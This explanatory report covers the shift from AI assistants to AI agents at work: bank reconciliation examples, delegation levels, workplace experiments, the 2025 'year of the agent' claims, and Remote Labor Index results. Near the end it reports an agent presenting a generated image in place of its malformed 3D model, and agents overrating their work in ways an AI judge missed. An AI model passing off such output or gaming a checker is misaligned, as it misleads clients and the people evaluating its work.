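# From AI assistants to AI agents at work: what changes when jobs are delegated to software

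## What is the difference between an AI assistant and an AI agent at work?

An AI assistant responds to a person's requests step by step while the person carries out the task and produces the result. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and using software tools without a person directing each step. Both usually run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph is using an assistant, while a software team that hands over a bug report and gets back a tested change to the code is using an agent.

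Agents differ from assistants mainly in that they act. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains the difference by the tools agents can use. They can call other software, write files and commit code, and these actions "can change state in the world", sometimes beyond what anyone intended. An agent's mistake may alter a record directly, whereas an assistant's bad suggestion does no harm until somebody uses it. For that reason, firms often have a person review an agent's work before it takes effect. At the payments company Stripe, staff review the code changes that agents write and approve more than 1,300 a week.

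People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. His post comments on a guide of the same name by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out each one, for example writing marketing copy and then translating it. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on what has happened so far.

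### A bank reconciliation with an assistant

A month-end bank reconciliation illustrates the difference well. An accountant compares the bank's record of an account with the organisation's own ledger and explains every discrepancy. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Bank Reconciliations* (2024) divides it into ten steps: gather the documents, compare the opening balances, mark the transactions that match, list the outstanding items, identify charges and interest that only the bank has recorded, look for errors, adjust the books, recalculate the balance, investigate any remaining discrepancies, and file the record.

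Suppose that the ledger shows $10,000.00 at the end of March and the bank shows $10,211.45. The bank has charged a fee of $35.00 and paid interest of $12.45, and nobody has entered either in the books. A payment of $234.00 appears twice in the ledger and only once on the statement. Together these three items explain the whole gap. (The balances are invented; the three amounts come from Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, a guide to doing this job in a chat window.)

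With an assistant, the bookkeeper downloads the statement and the ledger, uploads both and asks it to find the discrepancies. The assistant lists them and, in Anthropic's demonstration, also drafts 13 correcting entries worth $2,563.23. The bookkeeper checks the entries, replies that they look correct, asks for a file in the right format and imports it into the accounting system.

The model already does much of the reading and noticing, but it does nothing between requests, and only the bookkeeper changes the books. The bookkeeper also has to think of the difficult questions. For example, a payment that is in the ledger but missing from the statement may be a duplicate, or it may be a second, genuine payment that the bank has not yet cleared. Somebody has to check the invoices to find out.

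### The agent loop

Now the controller, who runs the accounts department, gives the job to an agent. The *goal* is to reconcile the March statement and prepare the correcting entries. The model drafts a *plan*, which will look much like the Georgia list. It then issues a *tool call*, a short structured instruction that the surrounding software carries out, for example to fetch the March entries from the ledger. The result returns to the model as an *observation*, which the model uses to choose its next step.

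Most of the transactions match, but the second payment of $234.00 does not. The plan was to list unmatched items as outstanding. The agent makes another tool call to open the folder of supplier invoices and finds a single invoice for both entries. Because the second entry is a duplicate, the agent *revises* the plan and drafts a reversal. It recalculates the balance, finds that the two sides agree and *stops*, returning the reconciliation with the draft entries attached.

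Anthropic describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Developers usually add other ways for the loop to end, such as a maximum number of turns or a checkpoint where the agent waits for a person. Sometimes the agent should stop before it reaches a finished answer. In one test assignment from *OfficeTown* (2026), a manager at a fictional company wants workpapers on customer deposits, card clearing and vendor credits. The agent must reconcile what it can, explain the remaining differences and list the evidence someone would need before adjusting the books.

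The loop is a few years old. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, trace it to research systems such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and their results, and Toolformer, which learned when to call other programs. They add that although the loop is easy to draw, it is hard to validate because the model has to choose the right sub-goal, recognise when an observation is incomplete and stop for the right reason. Errors can also compound, since each step builds on the ones before it.

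Some evidence from accounting suggests that observing results matters more than having tools. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconcile sets of accounting documents, compared several ways of helping them. Making tools available or rewording the instructions did little. Only forcing the model to revise its work in response to feedback from the ledger substantially improved the balance sheets. For this task, a model that can check its figures but doesn't is not much better than a chatbot.

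### What the scaffold adds

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop. For the reconciliation, file access lets the agent open the statement and the invoices without waiting for someone to upload them. A browser lets it reach a bank portal that offers no other connection. Code execution lets it match thousands of lines with a script instead of reading them one by one. Memory lets it track which items it has cleared and carry an unexplained item over to April. Permissions limit what the agent can do, so it might be able to read the ledger and draft entries but not post them.

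Zhu and Cai write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates the work. They attribute results to the combination of all four. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave a model better commands for searching, editing and testing code, and argued that such choices materially shape what the model does. Anthropic's engineers report that their coding agent kept making mistakes with file locations after it moved out of the main folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, without changing the model.

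The line between assistant and agent is blurry because both can have similar scaffolds. Anthropic treats a model with search, tools and memory as the basic building block of everything from simple workflows to agents, and chatbots have these too. A chatbot that searches the web and runs a calculation before it replies has also gone through a short loop. The same product can even work as either an assistant or an agent. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Agents for financial services*, describes ready-made templates, including a "general ledger reconciler" and a "month-end closer". An analyst can run a template as a desktop plug-in alongside other work, or the firm can run it unattended on a nightly schedule.

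Tool use is therefore a poor test of whether a system is an assistant or an agent. A more useful test is who directs the steps and who produces the result, though the answer is a matter of degree. Zhu and Cai warn against placing systems on a single scale of autonomy, because a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task and a more consequential environment are separate changes. A firm can give a weak model broad credentials or give a very capable one no authority to act.

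### Who answers for the result

When the agent does the reconciliation, it reads the files, finds the mismatch and drafts a correction. Its permissions determine whether it can also enter the correction in the books. Under Anthropic's *gl-recon*, a set of instructions for the ledger reconciler, the agent writes a report with one row for each mismatch, largest first. Each row gives both sides' figures and the likely cause. Other parts of the system then trace the important mismatches to their origin and prepare a package for sign-off.

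A person still signs off on work done by an agent. In *Best Practices for Bank Reconciliations* (2020), the Washington State Auditor's Office tells local governments to trace each reconciling item to its source and to have someone independent review the work, with a signature and a date. Staff who reconcile an account should not handle deposits or cheques, or be able to authorise electronic transfers, so that someone else can catch an error or a theft. The guide was written with human staff in mind, but its reasoning also implies that an agent that reconciles the bank account should not be able to pay suppliers from it. The AI accounting system described in *AccountAgent* (2026) enforces a similar rule in software by preventing any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. It also logs every action with its author and time.

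In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting work into pieces, and so raises the question of who is accountable. In the accounts department, the agent gets some authority, but the controller remains accountable. Tomašev and colleagues also list properties that make a task safer to delegate, including an outcome that is easy to verify and easy to undo. A reconciliation does fairly well on both, because someone can check whether the balances agree (although two errors can cancel out) and can easily delete a draft entry. A payment to the wrong supplier is much harder to reverse.

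### From exposure to delegation

A task is one piece of work, such as a reconciliation. A job is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds, and the bookkeeper's may include chasing late invoices, answering the auditors and training a new colleague. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as accounting clerk. Researchers who study AI and work mostly start from tasks, because a technology can take over some parts of a job while making the worker better at others. If an agent does every reconciliation in the office, it has taken over one of the bookkeeper's tasks, but that alone isn't enough to predict whether the job will survive.

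A task's exposure is how much AI could affect it, often measured by the time AI could save. Under a widely used 2024 definition by Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on it, would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. Augmentation means that the worker keeps the task and uses AI to do it faster or better. Delegation means handing the task to AI to carry out.

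*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) explains why a task's exposure, meaning how much AI can help the person responsible for it, can diverge from delegation, which changes who carries it out. Writing a radiology report is highly exposed because a model can greatly speed it up, but it can't be fully delegated because a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. The paper's opposite example is a bank reconciliation, where it argues that AI saved little time "when the model could only talk", while an agent with access to both systems can complete the task. This somewhat overstates the gap, since a chatbot that accepts uploaded files already saves much of the work of matching entries, but the distinction between exposure and delegation still holds.

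The same paper bases its index of the tasks agents could take over on a four-level scale. The scale covers only what is technically feasible, not what employers do or what the law allows. The last column of the table below applies it to the March reconciliation.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | The reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No meaningful role | Nothing that materially speeds up the task | The whole task | The records are on paper, out of the software's reach |
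| 1. Augmentation | Offers drafts, searches or suggestions at each step | Performs the task and produces the output | The bookkeeper uploads the files, checks the list and enters the corrections |
| 2. Partial delegation | Executes substantial parts from start to finish, given a goal | Performs at least one essential step, or reviews and corrects the work before use | The agent matches the transactions; the bookkeeper settles the $234.00 payment |
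| 3. Full delegation | Completes the whole task to a competent worker's standard | Assigns the task and accepts the result | The agent returns a finished reconciliation and the controller accepts it |

The machine does none of the work at level 0 and begins to contribute at level 1. At level 2 the person no longer directs every step, and at level 3 the person no longer has to finish or repair anything. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the hardest to place. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared their models' ratings with a blind human rating, the disagreement at the top of the scale was almost entirely over whether a person still needed to check work that an agent could complete on its own.

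The reconciliation has the same ambiguity. Supervisors signed off bookkeepers' work before agents existed, so a signature does not by itself lower the task to level 2. But if the controller has to reopen the invoices and trace every item again to be confident enough to sign, the task is only partly delegated, even if the file looks finished.

### What experiments on assistants found

The best-known early experiments with generative AI at work are all at level 1. The largest, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), first circulated in 2023, studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company. The company introduced an assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the workers could edit or ignore. The workers remained responsible for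 the conversation.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by 30%, and workers with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as those without it who had more than six months. The most skilled workers became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Some of the benefit seems to have come from learning, since workers who had been using the assistant still did better during outages than they had before it arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they had no data on wages or on the firm's overall demand for labour. The result also does not carry over to every help desk. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems, and that it caused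 some disruption to the work of top performers.

The consulting experiment showed more clearly how an assistant can mislead. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes how researchers randomly gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with access worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Those in the lower half of an initial assessment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. A second exercise required consultants to combine spreadsheet data with clues in interview notes, and the model missed the decisive clue. Consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting.

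Workers in the writing experiment also remained responsible for the task, but many left most of the writing to ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals realistic assignments in early 2023, such as press releases and delicate emails, and offered half of them ChatGPT for the second one. Average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Weaker writers again gained most. Those with low grades on the first assignment improved in both speed and quality, while strong writers mainly saved time. But a third of the group with access reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited, and most of those who did edit spent no more than two minutes on it. Those who edited for longer did not get better grades. Participants still read the assignment, decided whether to use the tool and handed in the text,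 and their bonus depended on the grade.

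## Why was 2025 called the "year of the agent", and did the prediction hold?

The early experiments all tested assistants. Towards the end of 2024, software companies also began to market agents, describing them as labour that a firm could hire. That marketing and a few remarks by technology executives in January 2025 produced the slogan that 2025 would be "the year of the agent". The prediction held up well for products but was premature for the workforce, with software development the main exception.

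### "Digital labor" in late 2024

Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, set out the idea in *How new digital workers will lead to an unlimited age*, published on 25 November 2024 in TIME, a magazine he owns. Benioff (2024) argued that earlier technology had only given people tools, whereas agents supply "intelligent, scalable digital labor". In his example, a large retailer's agents would answer customers, watch stock levels, reorder goods and deal with shipping companies during the holiday season without human involvement, which would be full delegation on Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's scale. He qualified this by saying that agents would "augment the work of humans", that nearly every job would change and some would disappear, and that agents without proper oversight could act against people's wishes.

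Three weeks later, on 17 December, Salesforce (2024) announced a matching product, Agentforce 2.0, a "digital labor platform" that would give companies a "limitless workforce". Its new sales skills started at $2 per conversation, so customers would pay for units of work, somewhat as they might pay a call centre. Salesforce contrasted agents with "copilots", a common name for assistants, which it said could not act on their own. Its best evidence was its report that Agentforce was resolving 83% of customer queries on the company's own help site without a human. Several of the customers it quoted were still describing plans, and the full release was not due until February. At the launch Benioff put the market for digital labor "in the trillions" of dollars, according to ERP Today's *Salesforce*.

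Others in the industry were more cautious. In Axios' *AI+ SF Summit* (2024), Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said autonomous agents were at least a year away. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) describes how Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had released experimental or limited agents by then. OpenAI had held back, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said 2025 was the year when "agents will work".

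### How three remarks became a slogan

Altman returned to the subject on the weekend of 5 January 2025 in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), a blog post mostly about OpenAI's history and his brief dismissal in 2023. He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He qualified this with "We believe", "may" and "first". A few agents doing useful work at a few firms would be enough for agents to have joined the workforce, but changing what companies produce would take much more.

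Some journalists left out the "may" in Altman's prediction. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opened by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025, and a VentureBeat (2025) subheading described them as joining "this year, Altman says". Both articles also quoted Altman's original words, so a careful reader could see the difference.

Within a day of Altman's post, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the opening keynote at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. "The age of AI Agentics is here," he told the audience (Seipel, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*). He called agents "the new digital workforce" and predicted that every company's IT department would become the "HR department of AI agents". Huang hedged less than Altman, though he also gave no date by which agents would do any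 particular job. In the same keynote, he launched a new range of graphics chips and a desktop computer for running AI models. An agent that works through many steps needs more computation than a chatbot that answers once, so Nvidia stood to gain whichever company's agents sold best.

The slogan came from Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts the World Economic Forum. On 21 January 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told an Axios journalist there that the world was "just on the verge" of agents. Axios first reported this in *OpenAI product chief says world is "on the verge" of AI agents* (2025), then published a fuller account two days later, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Weil's claim was narrower than the second headline. He said that "for us, I think," 2025 would be the year that ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world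 for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. He was describing OpenAI's plans for its own product, and the company released an agent that did such errands on the day the second article appeared.

Benioff also spoke at Davos about "digital workers". Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce aimed to get a billion agents to its customers within a year, and that the comparison with workers annoyed people whose jobs might be at risk. In a March talk, Weil repeated his prediction without the "I think" and added that people would soon ask how many agents they could have working for them at once (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*, 2025). Altman became more patient, writing that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". Nicoud quoted that line in *Meet your new AI workplace companion*, an article for IBM, which also sells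 agents.

Even some people who build agents were tired of the phrase by then. In a conference talk, the engineer and podcaster known as swyx named Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the phrase's promoters, and objected that people who make predictions often confuse what they want with what will happen (AI Engineer, 2025). In a game at the conference the day before, "agents" had come second among the buzzwords people were sick of hearing.

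### What the 2025 agents could do at launch

OpenAI's first general-purpose agent, Operator, came out on 23 January for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. In the launch video, Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Operator ran in its own web browser and used screenshots of the page to choose each action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. It could therefore use websites that had no separate interface for software.

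Operator's independence was limited. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it asked the user to take over for logins and payment details, and to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email. It declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application. The user had to watch it closely on email and financial sites, and it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. With these limits, a bookkeeper could not have delegated much of the month-end work to it.

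OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives test results for the model behind Operator. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs, it succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. The previous best system had managed 22.0%. OpenAI also ran a handful of everyday tasks ten times each:

| Task given to Operator | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a grocery list in a to-do app | 10 |
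| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a shop's deal on a particular soda | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with exact hours and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without those hints | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar web editor | 4 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse by size, price and energy efficiency | 3 |

These are small samples that OpenAI chose for illustration. The task was nearly the same in both concert hall examples, but success depended on whether the user already knew how the website worked. A user who has to supply that knowledge is still directing some of the steps.

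Deep research followed on 2 February. The user asked a question and could do something else while it searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes and wrote a report with citations. Reviewers liked it better than Operator. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* found it "impressively competent" in early tests, whereas Operator had struggled with basic tasks.

The weaknesses of deep research were harder to see than a failed booking. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) warned that the tool sometimes made up facts, could mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, reported some great results but pointed out that following the citations, which catches most invented claims, does not reveal important facts the tool never found. In OpenAI's own tests on expert-level tasks,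 the success rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours it would take a person, which suggests that human working time is an imperfect guide to difficulty.

On 24 February, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. It could search code, edit files, write and run tests, and submit the changes. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported that in early testing it finished in one pass some tasks that would normally take at least 45 minutes by hand. The company still described it as a collaborator that kept the developer "in the loop at every step", and planned to make its tool calls more reliable and add support for long-running commands. DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code* judged it capable but expensive. In March, a Chinese-founded startup opened Manus, a cloud-based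 general-purpose agent, to invited users.

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, on 16 May, and it went further towards delegation. A developer could assign several tasks at once, and Codex worked on each in a separate copy of the code for between 1 and 30 minutes. It ran the project's tests as it worked, then returned the results with a log of its actions. At launch, Codex had no internet access while working, and the developer could not correct it midway, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI's engineers mostly gave it repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. The company said that users still had to review all of the agent's code before using it, so the delegation was only partial.

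ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, incorporated Operator and came closest to the digital worker that had been advertised. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised that it would handle "complex tasks from start to finish" on its own computer, such as analysing three competitors and producing a slide deck. However, it scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, according to VentureBeat. That was more than double the score of Microsoft's assistant in Excel, but well short of what an accounts department would need. Its slideshows were still in beta and could look basic.

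### Newport's verdict and the coding exception

A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport reviewed the prediction in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and concluded that "none of that ended up happening". He argued that agents had not joined the workforce because nobody had produced an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

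Coding agents did take over real tasks from paid professionals in 2025. Newport acknowledged that these agents had become impressive, but he placed their success in "previous years" and treated it as the reason people had expected so much of 2025. However, Claude Code first appeared in February 2025 and the Codex agent in May, so both belong to the year he was judging.

The rest of Newport's verdict, that agents did not spread from software to most other office work, is well supported. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, completed only 2.5% of them to a professional's standard. Looking back on the year, Axios reported that businesses had hesitated to hand much work to models that still made mistakes.

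The same article gives an explanation from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box. Code is mostly text, it comes in separable pieces, and developers already work in short cycles of changing something and checking the result. Levie called other knowledge work "10 times messier". Codex, for example, could run a test, read the failure and try again, but there is no such test for a competitor analysis. Accounting falls in between, because a ledger that doesn't balance clearly contains an error.

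Newport also went too far in concluding that "we actually don't know how to build" digital employees. He cited the AI critic Gary Marcus, who held that language models would never be able to deliver them. A year of clumsy products is good evidence that the vendors were early, but much weaker evidence about what the next models would do, and new ones were already out when he wrote.

### Why the claim came back in 2026

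In January 2026 a report from Davos, summarised by OODA Loop, repeated the prediction for the new year: "This will actually be the year of agentic AI." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the report's author that Gemini 3, which Google had released in November 2025, had reached milestones that would let agents spread. Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, said he was already using agents to automate his IT department and had moved the affected staff to other work without layoffs. Both men were again selling what they recommended, though McDermott could at least point to his own firm's use of agents.

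Huang made the strongest version of the claim in March. "Claude Code and OpenClaw have sparked the agent inflection point," he said in a press release quoted in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* (Angelo, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent, first released in November 2025, that people can run on their own computers and connect to their everyday applications. Claude Code was a year old by March, but Anthropic had given it a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November as well. Huang's statement accompanied a toolkit for companies that want to build their own agents. If the turning point came with Claude Code and OpenClaw, his keynote of January 2025 had announced the age of agents about a year early.

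Some signs suggest that the change was more than marketing. A reader who had broadly agreed with Newport commented on his post that OpenClaw had changed their mind, because it could do "something serious" that a chatbot couldn't. Karpathy, who had wanted to wait a decade, had an agent look for more efficient ways to train a small language model. Angelo reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. This is a favourable case, since a computer can score each experiment automatically. Still, the agent chose and ran a long series of steps without a person in between, which few people would have trusted the first version of Operator to do.

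Huang's forecasts had meanwhile grown. He told journalists that in ten years Nvidia might grow from 42,000 to 75,000 employees, who would work with 7.5 million agents.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. The public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September. ChatGPT agent had scored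 27.4% at its launch, according to VentureBeat.

Newport and Todd can both be right, because Newport judged the industry by its own slogan after twelve months, while Todd compared a much larger group of forecasters with what had happened by late 2026. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which roughly fits the slogan's history. But mathematics scores measure what a model can do and revenue measures what customers will pay for, so neither directly shows how much work employers have delegated to agents.

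### Existence, use and output

Much of the disagreement about whether the prediction held comes from treating three claims as one: that working agents exist, that they are widely used, and that they change what companies produce.

The claim that agents exist had proved true by the end of 2025, and nobody seriously disputes it now. Claude Code and Codex could return usable work, and deep research could do so for some kinds of reading. Browser agents were also agents, though unreliable.

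At the end of 2025, wide use of agents mostly meant trying them out. A McKinsey survey that Angelo cites found in November that 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to scale up AI of any kind. As of December 2026, agents are clearly in wide use in software development, where firms such as Stripe use them routinely, but their use is less even in other fields. The revenue that Todd counted shows that a great many customers now pay for AI, but it includes spending on chatbots as well as agents.

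The most ambitious part of Altman's prediction, the claim about output, had not come true for companies in general by the end of 2025. It now holds at least partly in software, because agents have changed how firms write and test code, but it is still a forecast for most other industries. Even in software, more code does not automatically mean more or better products, since somebody has to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it.

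## How much paid work can agents finish without help?

By July 2026 the best AI agent could finish about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, up from one in forty the previous October. These figures come from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), one of several tests in which an agent attempts a piece of paid work without help. Agents score much higher on some tests with shorter tasks and complete instructions. But on the everyday work of one research organisation, even the best models of November 2026 fell short of what it expects from its staff. The scores vary so much mainly because the tests differ in the kind of work they include, how much the agent has to find out for itself and how strictly they are marked.

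### Real projects from freelancers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the RLI with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and they sold the researchers samples of past jobs, each with a brief, the input files and the finished product. The researchers added a smaller number of projects found elsewhere and kept 240 in total, across 23 fields including architecture, product design, data analysis, animation and game development.

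The projects are long by the standards of AI tests. They took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). One of the ten public projects is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments.

The agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and grade it as work a reasonable client would reject, work the client would accept, or acceptable work that is better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in the upper two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement with a written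 justification, and report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The automation rate counts a cheap logo and an expensive animation equally. A second measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, takes account of price. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls if a client always picks the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project) / (sum of the freelancers' prices)

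Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $600 for another, and an agent can complete only the first, for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost of the two projects falls only from $800 to $650, so autoflation is about 19%. If agents succeed mainly on small jobs, the automation rate will overstate how much they could save.

The RLI is also a selective sample of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that require talking to people, projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and back-end programming, which evaluators cannot easily inspect in a web viewer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that requiring output people can see or hear tilts the index towards multimedia work. The projects are easier than real freelancing because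 no client changes the brief halfway through, which raises the score, but leaving out some of the programming that agents do best lowers it. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all paid work that agents could do.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Soon after the RLI came out, its lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that things might look very different in five years. The best score rose sixfold within nine months. The table below gives the rates from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with the equivalent numbers of projects in the last column.

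| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

These percentages are imprecise because the counts are small. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% range for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%. An earlier published figure of 16.1% came from an incomplete run, but it differs from 15.8% by less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents could do by December.

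Better testing conditions explain part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The three newest had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Kdenlive for video. The Anthropic models ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI model in Codex. The testers added a tool that let each model take screenshots, click and type, so it could use ordinary programs as well as the command line.

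More time and software cannot explain all of the increase in scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more programs when it scored about 4%. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ran in the same scaffold. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects, although it also had a larger budget.

The testers also introduced a "worker-critic loop". Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a second agent reviews each result as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results and let the agents make good use of a larger budget. No person takes part, so this still counts as working without help, but a single request to a chatbot would not produce the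 same quality.

Each project had a spending cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per piece of text processed. The testers chose the caps so that few projects would reach them. If every project did, a client who gave all 240 to Fable 5 would spend $36,000 for 38 acceptable results, or almost $950 each. The equivalent maximum for Opus 4.8 is $600, close to the $633 that a freelancer charged on average. These figures leave out the cost of finding the good results among the bad ones. A client who had to try every project might therefore save nothing if spending reached the caps, though one who knew in advance which projects would succeed could save a lot.

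The failures have also become less obvious. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show GPT-5.5's 3D model, but the model was a malformed, untextured block. The Center for AI Safety displays three of Fable 5's results, including the ring, and says that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

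### Why an automated judge gave too much credit

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge, an agent, opened both sets of files in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier systems by adjusting a single threshold until its overall pass rate matched the 3.3% from human evaluation. They then applied it to two models that were not used in the calibration.

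| Agent | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems (calibration) | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That made it useful for comparing models, but its pass rates were far too high. A researcher relying on it in mid-2026 would have concluded that agents could do almost a fifth of these projects, when the true figure for the same two models was 6% to 8%.

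The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, the judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry from several sides. An agent that cannot reliably operate the software may look only at the picture, which is good.

The worker-critic loop may have made the problem worse. The newer agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which may also have made another AI judge more likely to rate it highly. The published comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the judge's poor computer skills. If this effect is real, firms that use one agent to approve another's work should be careful, because the work may improve most in the ways the checking agent can detect.

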